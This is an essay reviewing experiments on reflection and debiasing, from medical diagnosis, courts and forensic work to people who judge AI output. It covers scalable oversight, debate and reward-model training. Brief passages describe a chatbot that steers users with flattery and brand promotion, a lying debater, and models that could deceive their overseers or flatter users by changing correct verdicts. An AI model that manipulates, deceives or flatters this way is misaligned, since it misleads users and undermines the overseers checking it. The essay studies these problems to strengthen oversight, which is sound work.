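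Records of how long doctors take can't show whether extra time alone makes diagnoses more accurate. Among the 117 residents, correct diagnoses took 115 seconds on average and wrong ones 129, probably because people spend longer on cases they find hard. In the Swiss experiment, physicians who spent longer on their first diagnoses were somewhat more accurate, perhaps because they were more careful people.

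### Right answers that students wrote down and rejected

Lambe and colleagues reported the clearest null result for the full procedure. They randomly assigned 186 medical students to diagnose four cases by first impression or by guided reflection with either two or six alternative diagnoses.

| Condition | First diagnosis correct | Final diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list |
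|---|---|---|---|
| First impression only | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Two alternatives requested | 49% | 42% | 70% |
| Six alternatives requested | 45% | 41% | 72% |

Students who reflected corrected 30 wrong diagnoses but changed 40 right ones to wrong ones. The difference could be due to chance, but their accuracy did not improve. The students often thought of the right diagnosis and then ranked another above it. They seem to have lacked the knowledge to choose between the possibilities, and an instruction to list more of them could not supply that knowledge.

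The students asked for six alternatives gave only about three on average. Their confidence in the first diagnosis changed by almost the same amount as that of students asked for two. This result gives no support for Sanna and colleagues' proposal that a long list strengthens the original belief, but the test was weak because most students stopped before reaching six.

### Teaching doctors to catch their own biases

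In medicine, a cognitive forcing strategy usually means a habit that doctors learn and then prompt themselves to use, such as always looking for a second injury after finding the first. In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues taught such strategies to 145 medical students in a 90-minute seminar with practice cases and feedback. Another 46 students had that time for private study instead. About three weeks later, the researchers hid six test cases in an ordinary 48-question exam.

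Two cases had a second diagnosis that students could easily miss, such as a dislocated finger joint on an X-ray that also showed a broken hand bone. Two had an uncommon diagnosis that resembled a common one. The other two had only one diagnosis, to check whether training made students see problems that weren't there.

| Result | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
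| Identified that second diagnosis | 54% | 48% |
| Gave a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Identified the uncommon diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of the differences was significant. A small benefit is still possible, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, and the groups came from successive rotations instead of random assignment. But both groups reported nonexistent second diagnoses more often than they found real ones, and students who can't read an X-ray well will not gain much from a habit of looking at it again.

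Deliberate reflection also failed to become a habit when Kuhn and colleagues taught it to residents in general practice. The residents studied three worked examples and then explained the procedure on video to an imaginary colleague. They explained it perfectly in 11 of the 17 usable videos. One to three weeks later, these residents and an untrained group diagnosed new cases while thinking aloud, with no reminder to reflect. Points against a diagnosis and alternatives to it made up 31% of the trained residents' remarks and 29% of the untrained group's. The two groups did not differ significantly in time or accuracy either.

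Only 56 of the 99 residents came to both sessions, and thinking aloud may have made everyone more reflective. The residents' teachers said they always expected trainees to consider several diagnoses, so the untrained group may already have been doing much of what the course taught. Even so, the result fits the earlier evidence on transfer.

### Knowledge as a protection against bias

Teaching doctors about the diseases themselves has worked better in at least one experiment. In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) gave 91 Brazilian medical residents two hours of practice in telling similar diseases apart. Half worked on causes of chronic diarrhoea and half on causes of jaundice. The residents compared the diagnoses for each case, listed the findings that distinguished them, and checked their work against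 tables prepared by experts.

A week later, the residents saw a case of either inflammatory bowel disease or hepatitis. They then diagnosed new cases, half involving diarrhoea and half jaundice. None of the new cases had the same diagnosis as the earlier case. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Practice the week before | Had just seen a lookalike | Had not seen a lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| On this group of diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 |
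| On the other group of diseases | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Practice on the relevant diseases raised the residents' accuracy by 0.16 when a lookalike might mislead them, and by a nonsignificant 0.05 when there was no such risk. All the residents had practised the same kind of reflection, so a general habit of reflecting can't explain the difference. They apparently had to know which findings distinguished the diseases they were considering. The protection was also limited, since residents who had practised on jaundice were still open to bias on diarrhoea.

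Norman (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, similarly concluded from the wider literature that teaching people to recognise biases did not reduce errors, while helping them reorganise their knowledge had small but consistent benefits. Norman also doubted that anyone had established how many diagnostic errors biases cause. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a lecture for emergency-medicine residents, instead attributed medical errors largely to faulty thinking and considered the mixed evidence on bias training mildly favourable. If most errors come from missing knowledge, a reflection form can do little about them.

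*Debiasing and Educational Interventions in Medical Diagnosis* (Tung and Melchiorre, 2022) reviewed 17 studies that tried to reduce biases in diagnosis. Eight reported better accuracy, five reported no improvement and four measured something else. None examined decisions about real patients or followed participants for long. Only 30 of the 1,530 participants were attending physicians, the senior doctors who take final responsibility for patients.

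### Forensic assessment and social work

Forensic assessors sometimes have to judge a past decision after learning that it ended badly. For example, after a patient attacks someone, a court may ask whether the therapist was negligent in judging the patient safe. Weber and colleagues simulated this problem in their hindsight study of 52 students and 49 professionals. The table gives the participants' average ratings of the offender's risk.

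| Group | Not told that he reoffended | Told | Told, but instructed to disregard it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57.4 | 78.5 | 63.9 |
| Professionals | 44.6 | 49.7 | 45.2 |

The instruction removed about 69% of the students' bias. It did not require them to generate counterarguments, and it made the desired change obvious, so some students may have lowered their ratings just to comply.

The professionals showed no significant bias, but each condition had only 13 to 22 of them, so this is weak evidence that they had none. The 95% confidence interval for their bias runs from about −10 to 20 points, and the upper end is nearly as large as the students' bias. Everyone rated the same half-page case, so the study did not test how professionals would do on a long file.

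Weber and colleagues cite a review that found only two other tests of debiasing in forensic work in 20 years. In one, a text urging mental health professionals to look inward and recognise their own biases did not reduce the bias blind spot. The other, a master's thesis, found that considering the opposite reduced confirmation bias among forensic psychologists. Weber and colleagues suggest that instructions work better when they concern the specific task and are given at the moment of judgment. That is plausible, but three studies, each of a different bias, can't establish it.

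The evidence from social work is thinner still and less encouraging. Featherston, Shlonsky and colleagues (2019), in *Interventions to Mitigate Bias in Social Work Decision-Making*, found four relevant studies, three on mental health diagnosis and one on returning children to their families. The only study that tested considering the opposite found no effect on decisions. An online course reportedly reduced errors, as did a nomogram, a chart for combining the probability of a condition with new evidence. Users of a nomogram don't have to weigh the evidence themselves, whereas someone who has thought of a good objection must still decide how much it should count.

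### Swedish judges and a witness with a criminal record

For *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts* (2017), Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues wrote to all 667 professional judges at Sweden's municipal courts and to 738 lay judges, who decide cases alongside them but have no legal training. The letter described an assault trial in which one witness had served two years in prison for weapons offences. Judges had to say how far this conviction damaged his credibility. Before answering, some had to write down why it might matter and why it might not.

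| Judges | Instruction | Number | Conviction does not matter | Somewhat | Clearly or strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | None | 143 | 76% | 20% | 5% |
| Professional | Give reasons for and against | 96 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Lay | None | 201 | 63% | 30% | 7% |
| Lay | Give reasons for and against | 171 | 61% | 30% | 8% |

The researchers estimated an 87% probability that giving reasons made professional judges treat the conviction as less relevant, and they called this weak evidence. For lay judges, the probability was only 38%. Most judges in both groups gave the conviction no weight even without the instruction to give reasons, so the instruction could change little.

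The groups may also have differed in who replied. Far fewer professional judges replied from the group that had to give reasons, perhaps because the busiest skipped the longer form. The researchers also excluded anyone in that group who left the reasons blank. That group therefore included only judges willing to do extra writing, while the other judges only had to answer a short question.

The right answer is also unclear. A conviction for dealing in illegal weapons might reasonably reduce a witness's credibility a little. Zenker and colleagues did not set a correct answer in advance, and counted a bias as present only if the two groups differed significantly. By that standard, an ineffective instruction would look the same as a group with no bias to correct.

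### Experience, feedback and willingness to reflect

Experience can make people less prone to some biases and more prone to others. Professional judges gave the conviction less weight than lay judges did, and national risk analysts showed less confirmation bias than students. But in the 2010 experiment, earlier cases misled only the more experienced residents, perhaps because they relied more on remembered patients. Beginners may have less of this bias but still be unable to use reflection effectively. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes another experiment by Mamede in which conscious deliberation improved residents' accuracy on complex cases, while medical students did worse.

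Experience probably helps most when people find out how their judgments turned out. Weber and colleagues suspect that forensic professionals resist hindsight bias because peers, lawyers and judges regularly scrutinise their assessments, but they did not test this. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* recommends giving clinicians regular feedback on their diagnoses, but notes that clinicians have few incentives to use it. Researchers also need to know the right answers in order to count mistakes. Medical trials can use cases with a confirmed diagnosis, but in the forensic and court experiments nobody knew the correct rating.

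Deliberate reflection takes five to seven minutes per case, so reflecting on 40 cases would take between three and five hours. Mamede and colleagues consider the full version too slow and tiring for ordinary practice, and Pauker and Wong argued that doctors should use reflection selectively. But doctors may not know which cases need it. Costa Filho and colleagues asked their students how many of the 12 lesions they had diagnosed correctly, and the estimates did not correlate significantly with the students' real scores. People who reflect only when they feel unsure may therefore skip many of the cases they have got wrong.

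## Reflection instructions for people who judge AI output

The doctors in these experiments formed their own first diagnosis, but an overseer usually starts from an answer written by an AI system. The overseer therefore has to question that answer as well as their own judgment.

Overseers can err by accepting AI output that is wrong (overreliance) or by rejecting output that is right (underreliance). Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, count reliance as appropriate only when people avoid both. An instruction that led overseers to reject everything would end overreliance but make their verdicts useless.

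### Steps that people must complete before accepting advice

In research on AI, cognitive forcing is a step that software makes people complete before they can accept a recommendation, whereas for the doctors it was a habit. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested such steps as an alternative to explanations, which are meant to help people spot bad advice but can also make it more persuasive. The experiment compared three forcing designs with simple explanations and had 199 participants. Forcing reduced overreliance, but participants liked it less.

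Later papers differ on what those participants had to do. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) write that participants had to consider why the AI's suggestion might be wrong, which would be a form of considering the opposite. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, instead describe withholding information or making people decide before they saw the recommendation. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (2023) explains forcing similarly. If the second description is right, the experiment supports deciding for oneself first, but it is not evidence that listing objections helps.

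Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing helped participants with a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy mental effort and seek it out, more than it helped others. The overseers in an organisation who most need a push to think may therefore benefit least from it. But Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between people with high and low need for cognition when they judged loan applications with an AI's help.

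*Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition* (Vejandla and colleagues, 2026) tested three cognitive forcing steps with 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, none of the steps reduced the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

Changing the advice worked better in an earlier experiment on similar decisions. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system only flagged features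 of the case without recommending anything, their decisions stayed unbiased. Flags alone leave the overseer no biased recommendation to correct, but the two experiments used different materials, so they don't prove that flags work better than forcing.

The idea that withholding information makes people think has mixed support too. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

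Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and tested cognitive forcing, explanations or other interventions. They classed the effect as positive in seven, negative in five and not explicit in six. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22, so there is very little evidence about people who judge AI output for a living.

### Questioning the plan behind a draft

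Ghosh and colleagues tested prompts that clearly ask for reflection. Many AI systems now write a plan before they carry out a task, and a mistake in the plan can spoil everything that follows. In the study, 214 people in Britain and the United States reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o produced for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans each contained one deliberate error (a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft.

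Participants rated how ready the work was, completed their assigned prompt, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it.

| Group | People | Task before giving feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 60 | Click a button to continue |
| Assumptions | 45 | Choose a step of the plan and identify what the AI had assumed |
| What if | 50 | Choose the most critical step and work out what would happen if it failed or changed |
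| Both | 59 | Complete the assumptions prompt, then the what-if prompt |

The assumptions group accepted faulty work least often and the what-if group most often. That difference was significant, and the reported effect size implies a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. No other two groups differed significantly in overreliance. The experiment therefore did not establish that examining assumptions works better than no prompt or both prompts, although the assumptions group had a lower average rate of overreliance than either. The test also treated each person's three answers as if they came from three different people, which makes a chance difference look more reliable than it is.

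A second analysis, which did allow for repeated answers by the same person, most likely predicted mistakes that the paper describes as correct answers. As reported, it reverses the result, giving the assumptions group less than half the odds of accurate feedback that the group without a prompt had (an odds ratio of 0.45). But it also ranks all four groups in exactly the opposite order from the raw data, and it makes feedback more accurate on the faulty plans, where the raw data show it was less accurate. If the outcome was mislabelled, the assumptions prompt roughly halved the odds of a mistake, and the evidence for it is stronger than the paper claims. Neither reading is reliable until someone checks the coding.

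Ghosh and colleagues suggest that two prompts might do worse than one because completing both takes more effort and may spread people's attention over several kinds of question without helping them find the basic flaw in a plan. Participants found the pair more mentally demanding than the assumptions prompt alone. They also rated the pair the most helpful, so an organisation that chose prompts by asking its staff would probably make the wrong choice.

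The what-if prompt may have done badly because it is hard to imagine a step failing and then trace the consequences through the rest of the plan. Assumptions are easier to find. One of 12 people the researchers interviewed separately had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it. After reading the prompt about assumptions, this person went back to one step and noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information that wasn't in the source document.

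The assumptions prompt also gave participants more help than the what-if prompt. GPT-4o had written possible assumptions for each step, and participants could pick one from a list or write their own. The what-if prompt was a fixed template with no ideas about the particular plan. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the supplied content, as it did when people read counterarguments instead of writing them. Testing the assumptions prompt with a blank box instead of a list would separate the two explanations.

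### Warnings that ask for a written reply

*AI Watchdog* tested whether a warning works better when people have to reply to it. Its 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them, for instance by flattering them or promoting a brand. An animated dog on the screen warned some participants when this happened, while others received a briefing on such tactics beforehand. Half of each group also had to write something, either a reply to the warning or an exercise after the briefing. A control group had no help.

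Participants in the control group followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Those who saw a simple warning followed significantly fewer, 53.7%. Those who also had to write a reply followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment is too small to show that writing a reply did harm, but the results don't support requiring one. Neither form of briefing significantly reduced compliance.

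Few participants seemed aware of the manipulation. They could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. The simple warnings changed what people chose but did not make them flag more messages. An overseer's ability to explain what is wrong with an answer may therefore be a poor predictor of whether they will reject it.

Following fewer recommendations was an improvement here only because the recommendations were bad. A warning that made people distrust all advice would have reduced the number they followed just as much.

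### Reading the model's arguments for both answers

Participants in these experiments could check most of the AI's work against a source or their own common sense, but overseers increasingly have to judge answers on subjects they don't know. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways for a weaker judge, such as a person, to reliably check a more capable AI system.

An encouraging 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues found that people who questioned a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that participants were less likely to answer factual questions correctly if they had gone beyond one exchange with the model. Perhaps participants simply answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy stops working once the model knows everything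 its overseer knows.

For their first study, Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions that few people could answer, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 online participants received one two-choice question on each subject. The model had already answered the questions, getting exactly three of each person's four right. Participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

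Participants first gave their own answer and the probability that it was correct. Half of them then read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. This is a form of considering the opposite in which the arguments are supplied, and the researchers cite Lord, Lepper and Preston as their reason for trying it. All participants could then question the model freely before giving a final probability. The instructions suggested asking for specific facts first, testing each answer separately and asking the model for its reasoning. Participants typically spent about seven minutes on a question.

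| Result | No arguments | Arguments for both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 69% | 73% |
| Final probability given to the model's answer by someone who began at 50% | 83% | 74% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

(The second row converts the average shift in each group, 1.60 and 1.07 on the log-odds scale, into a probability.)

Questioning the model raised participants' overall accuracy from 55% to 71%, but this was still significantly below the 75% they would have achieved by accepting every answer the model gave. Telling half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus for effective questioning made no significant difference.

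The arguments had no significant benefit overall. The published confidence intervals for the two groups imply that the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 10. The arguments did make people more sceptical of the model, and people who read them were significantly more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so the result needs replication.

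Participants gave the correct final answer to 72 (38%) of the 192 questions that the model had answered wrongly. If the two groups did equally well where the model was right, the totals imply that participants correctly answered about 46% of the questions it got wrong with the arguments and 30% without. In 20 of the 72 conversations, the model switched to supporting the correct answer. In another 40, participants noticed that it contradicted itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both.

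A gain on the model's errors counts for less as the model improves. Let a be the share of questions that the model gets right, w the rise in the judge's accuracy where the model is wrong, and l the fall where it is right. The overall change is

(1 − a) × w − a × l

If a model is right 75% of the time, and a reflection instruction makes judges 16 points more accurate on its wrong answers and no less accurate on its correct ones, their overall accuracy rises by 4 points. If the model were right 95% of the time, the same 16-point improvement would add only 0.8 points overall, and a drop of less than one point in judges' accuracy on the correct answers would cancel that gain. Catching rare errors may still be worth a small loss of overall accuracy if those errors are dangerous.

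Scepticism worsened the Brier score. Recchia and colleagues explain that people who had not read the arguments mostly deferred to the model with high confidence, and that this helped their score because the model was right three times out of four. The result might be different with a less reliable model.

Supplied arguments also influence the judge. If one argument is more persuasive for reasons unrelated to the truth, reading both will not cancel the bias.

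The paper names a GPT-3.5 model in its description of the method and a GPT-4 model in its introduction. Both date from 2023 and are far weaker than current models. One of the main ways participants beat the model was by catching it in a contradiction. The researchers point out that this would not work on a model that deceives competently or one whose mistakes are consistent with each other.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

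Seven minutes without outside sources gives people little chance to check an answer. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each over several weeks and asked them to research each one online for about 20 minutes. Participants stated a probability, read an answer by GPT-4 that was correct 75% of the time, did their research and stated a final probability.

Half of them also received a list of points to check, which resembled a reflection protocol except that the model under review had written it. For a Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral, the first suggestion was to look up the exact meaning of the word that the model had translated as "cry".

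The lists did not help. Participants with the lists were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the lists did significantly worse, but this did not recur in the second wave of 39. People in the second wave received $15 for most of their correct answers and could stop once they had reached a conclusion. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. A list of poor questions can take up time that an overseer would have spent on better ones.

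In both groups, doing research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, and the bonus in the second wave did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increased confidence to confirmation bias. A wrong answer to a legal question may describe the relevant rule correctly but misapply it. Someone who looks up the rule finds that the model was right about it, and may therefore trust the conclusion more.

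The research had some value, because confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. The rise in confidence also does not prove that people avoided contrary evidence, since they may have looked for it and lacked the knowledge to recognise it. But all the participants had stated their own view before they saw the model's answer, so deciding first was not enough to protect them from becoming more confident in wrong answers.

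Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but the result raises the possibility that an overseer should research a question, not just guess, before reading the AI's answer.

### Asking a model whether it could be wrong

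Language models also judge other models' output, so an instruction that helps people might help them too. The first study came close to showing this by accident. The researchers had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's way of questioning on new problems. GPT-3.5 got 75% of these problems right on its own. No participant's method raised that by the 10 points needed for the bonus, but one came close, at 84.9%. That participant had held unusually long conversations, and Recchia and colleagues suspect that the extra steps just gave the model more opportunity to correct itself.

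In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) tried a much shorter prompt, "could you be wrong?", borrowed from research on considering the opposite. The argument for it is that a model may have learned the objections to an answer during training but will not produce them unless asked. Hills asked ChatGPT-4o three kinds of question and followed each reply with this prompt.

The first task was to assign each word in a list to Sara or John. The model gave Sara all the words about home and family and John all the words about work, and its reply to the follow-up attributed this to gender stereotypes. The second was a multiple-choice question about a disease of the Glianorex, an organ that does not exist. The model chose an answer as if the disease were real, then described it as apparently fictional. The third asked about the "too much choice" effect, the claim that people given more options choose less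 often or are less satisfied. The model described the effect and its best-known experiment but mentioned failed replications and critical reviews only after the follow-up. A review of 50 experiments had already found an average effect close to zero.

Hills ran each case more than ten times with similar results, and saw comparable behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all available in July 2025. The demonstration shows that one short question can bring out relevant information that a first answer omits, which is useful in itself to an overseer who reads the second reply.

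Hills's test doesn't show that the question makes a model a better judge. Hills did not score accuracy or compare the prompt with a neutral one, such as a request for more detail. All three published replies began by agreeing that the model could be wrong. Because Hills chose cases in which the first answer was flawed, a model that agreed every time, whether or not it had made a mistake, would have passed.

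Hills also cites Herzog and Hertwig's experiment on second estimates. The advantage of their instruction depended on how accuracy was measured, so the experiment only weakly supports using the same method on models.

A proper test would ask a model the reflection question after both correct and incorrect verdicts and count how many it changes in each direction. In Lambe and colleagues' study of medical students, reflection turned more correct diagnoses into incorrect ones than the reverse. A model that has learned to please its users might do worse, because the question suggests that they are dissatisfied with its verdict.

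## What a reflection protocol for overseers must specify and show

Developers could train AI systems on the judgments that overseers reach after a set course of reflection, instead of on their first preferences. Whether this would make the systems safer depends on what overseers have to do and how much bias remains afterward.

### Training on what people approve after reflection

Irving and Askell made the best-known case for this idea in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They argue that human values are too complex to write down as rules, so AI systems must learn them from people's answers to many questions. But people have biases, lack specialist knowledge and cannot think through every hard problem. Irving and Askell imagine pointing out a person's biases, giving them all the world's knowledge and letting them think for as long as they like. They suggest that AI systems should aim for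 "the answer they give then, after these limitations have been removed". Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium.

Nobody can carry out that process, so a reflection protocol is at best a rough substitute, and it deals mainly with bias. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased judgment as only one of five weaknesses in human supervision. The others are contested values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what might have happened, and too little expertise to check the work.

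Irving and Askell hoped that debate could supply some of the missing knowledge. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. If one system recommends a holiday in Bali, the other may object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the first may reply that an express service takes two weeks. The judge can check both points even though they might not have thought of either.

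Debate could also make bias worse. If judges welcome misleading evidence that suits them and reject corrections, training will favour systems that supply such evidence. It will favour systems that expose a bias if judges change their minds when someone points it out. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works only with judges above some threshold of ability, but they called this an intuition and did not know whether people are above it.

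They therefore proposed looking for "superjudges", modelled on the small group of forecasters who consistently beat everyone else in the Good Judgment Project. Researchers could compare people's verdicts with those of experts, or of people who had more time, and then select or train the best judges. This selection might introduce its own bias, for example if the experts share one. Judges can also fail for reasons other than bias. In one of Irving and Askell's informal trials, a layperson sided with the lying debater because they misunderstood the question. When Irving and Askell let judges ask questions in a second debate, every judge identified the honest debater.

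### What the instructions have to settle

"Consider the opposite" is too vague to serve as a protocol, because two organisations could adopt the phrase and ask their reviewers for quite different work. A written protocol has to name the bias it targets, because asking for objections would make reviewers who are already too harsh even less accurate. An organisation should therefore have specialists check a sample of answers to find out whether its reviewers are too harsh or too lenient.

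The protocol must also say when reviewers have to reflect. Reviewers' own doubt is a poor trigger, because the medical students who diagnosed skin lesions could not tell how many they had got wrong. A better trigger is a feature of the question, such as whether someone might act on the answer. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, raises the question of whether people can learn how long to spend on each judgment. Ideally they would decide quickly on both very easy and very hard cases, because more thought is unlikely to change either result.

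A protocol must also specify who supplies the reasons, and how many. Reviewers can raise only the objections they know enough to think of, while an AI system can supply others but may mislead. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested something similar with 416 raters on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from a model, in random order and each with a short argument. On questions the model got wrong when it answered alone, committees of three raters were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with the candidates. When the model's favourite was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of tasks and 16% on another. The researchers treat these comparisons as observational, so other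 differences between the conditions may explain part of the drop. Still, the results give little reason to expect that a list of alternatives from the model under review will make people more critical of it.

The remaining choices are the order of the steps, how to combine the first and revised ratings, and when to stop. These choices determine how much a poor objection can affect the final rating. If the revised rating always replaces the first, a reviewer who invents a fault will replace a correct rating with a wrong one.

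### An example protocol

This example protocol is for reviewers who overrate fluent answers to factual questions. It applies to every answer that someone might act on and to a random tenth of the rest.

1. Read the question but not the AI's answer. Look up the most important fact and write it down with its source.
2. Read the answer. Consider what rating the same content would deserve if it were clumsily written, then give a first rating from 0 to 100. The form locks this rating.
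3. Write down up to two specific ways in which the answer may be wrong. If two minutes of looking produce none, write "none found".
4. Check each objection against a source and mark it as confirmed, refuted or unresolved. Stop ten minutes after opening the question and mark anything unfinished as unresolved.
5. If any objection is confirmed or unresolved, give a second rating.
6. If an objection is confirmed, the second rating counts. If none is confirmed but one is unresolved, the average of the two ratings counts and a specialist looks at the answer. Otherwise the first rating stands.

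Suppose a parent asks an AI how to give a child a fever medicine. The reviewer looks up the dose for the child's weight in the leaflet. The AI's answer is warm and clear and gives the right dose, so the reviewer rates it 85. The reviewer then writes that the interval between doses may be wrong and the daily limit may be missing. The answer does include the limit, but it says to wait four hours between doses, and the leaflet says six. The reviewer lowers the rating to 15, and this second rating is the one that counts.

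If the answer had said six hours, both objections would have failed and the rating would have stayed at 85. If the reviewer had wondered whether the medicine was safe with another medicine the child takes, and had found nothing about it in ten minutes, the second rating might have been 55. The recorded rating would then be 70, and a pharmacist would look at the answer.

The first step alone would not have caught the mistake, because the reviewer looked up a fact that was correct. Recchia and colleagues' participants had the same problem when their research made them more confident in wrong answers. The second step adapts Lord, Lepper and Preston's question to ask about style instead of results. Earlier studies give some reason for each step, but nobody has tested the two together. The protocol also depends on having a leaflet. A reviewer of an argument in a new field of research might mark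 every objection as unresolved.

### Why pooling judges leaves a shared bias

Developers usually collect judgments from many people. Suppose n independent reviewers rate an answer that deserves the rating T. They all have the same bias b, and their ratings scatter around their common average with a standard deviation of σ. The error of their mean rating M is b plus the average of n random errors. That average has an expected value of zero and a variance of σ²/n, so the expected squared error is

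E[(M − T)²] = b² + σ²/n

If the shared bias b is 6 and the standard deviation σ of reviewers' independent errors is 12, the expected squared error of their average judgment is 180 for one reviewer, 41.8 for 25 and 36.1 for 1,000. Adding reviewers cannot reduce it below 36, but halving the bias would reduce it to 9.1 for 1,000 reviewers.

Reviewers who work under the same conditions may also share some of their random errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with 1,000 raters in groups of 200, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between errors within each group. The raters' average is then only as precise as that of about 48 independent raters. In the example above, this would raise the squared error from 36.1 to about 39, nearly all of it still due to the shared bias.

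A protocol can even make a panel's average rating less accurate while making each reviewer more accurate. Suppose one reviewer rates an answer 20 points too high and another rates it 10 points too low, so their average is 5 points too high. After both read the same list of considerations, their ratings are 10 and 6 points too high. Each rating is now more accurate, but the average is 8 points too high. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) describes this as a race between individual accuracy and diversity. This is a reason to have reviewers write their own objections and rate each answer before discussing it.

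UK AISI lists several ways to get a better signal from the same raters, such as pooling their answers, letting them discuss, giving them AI assistance and giving more weight to confident answers. Shi and colleagues got discouraging results when they used confidence to decide whether to trust people or a model on each question. Across 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and pairings of people with a model, even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than always using the better of the two sources.

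The agenda also includes the question of whether extra time for reflection is worth the training data that it costs. The formula for pooled error gives a rough answer. If reflection lowers the bias from b to c but leaves time for only m ratings instead of n, and the scatter stays the same, it pays when

b² − c² > σ²(1/m − 1/n)

If σ is 12 and reflection cuts the number of ratings from 25 to 5, the right side is 23. Reflection is then worthwhile if it halves a bias of 8 points, which makes the left side 48, but not if it halves a bias of 3 points, which makes the left side less than 7. If reflection instead cuts the number of ratings from 2,500 to 500, the right side is about 0.2 and reflection is worthwhile in both cases. The case for spending time on reducing bias therefore gets stronger as a developer collects more ratings.

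### How much a partial reduction achieves

Overseers often choose between two answers instead of rating one. Suppose 55% of unbiased judges would prefer the sound answer to a fluent but faulty one. An 8-point bias towards fluent writing lowers this to 47%, and a protocol that removes half the bias raises it to 51%. The table shows the chance that a majority of independent judges chooses the sound answer.

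| Share preferring the sound answer | 1 judge | 101 judges | 1,001 judges | 10,001 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% (no bias) | 55% | 84% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 51% (half the bias) | 51% | 58% | 74% | 98% |
| 47% (full bias) | 47% | 27% | 3% | under 0.1% |

Removing half the bias changes the result here because it raises the share above 50%. If the bias were 12 points, removing half would raise the share only from 43% to 49%, and enlarging the panel would still make it more likely to choose the faulty answer. An organisation therefore cannot tell from the percentage of bias removed whether its verdicts will be right.

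A narrow majority also gives a weak training signal. In the usual model of how reward models learn from choices, the difference between the two answers' rewards is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of judges who prefer the sound answer. The difference is 0.20 for unbiased judges, −0.12 with the full bias and 0.04 with half of it. Halving the bias therefore gives the sound answer the higher reward, but by only a fifth of the margin that unbiased judges would produce.

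Training can magnify that loss. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain that, under ideal conditions, a change of Δr in the reward difference multiplies the odds of producing one answer over the other by exp(Δr / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the system close to its starting point. With half the bias left, Δr is 0.04 − 0.20 = −0.16. If λ is 0.05, the odds of the sound answer are about 4% of what they would have been with unbiased judges.

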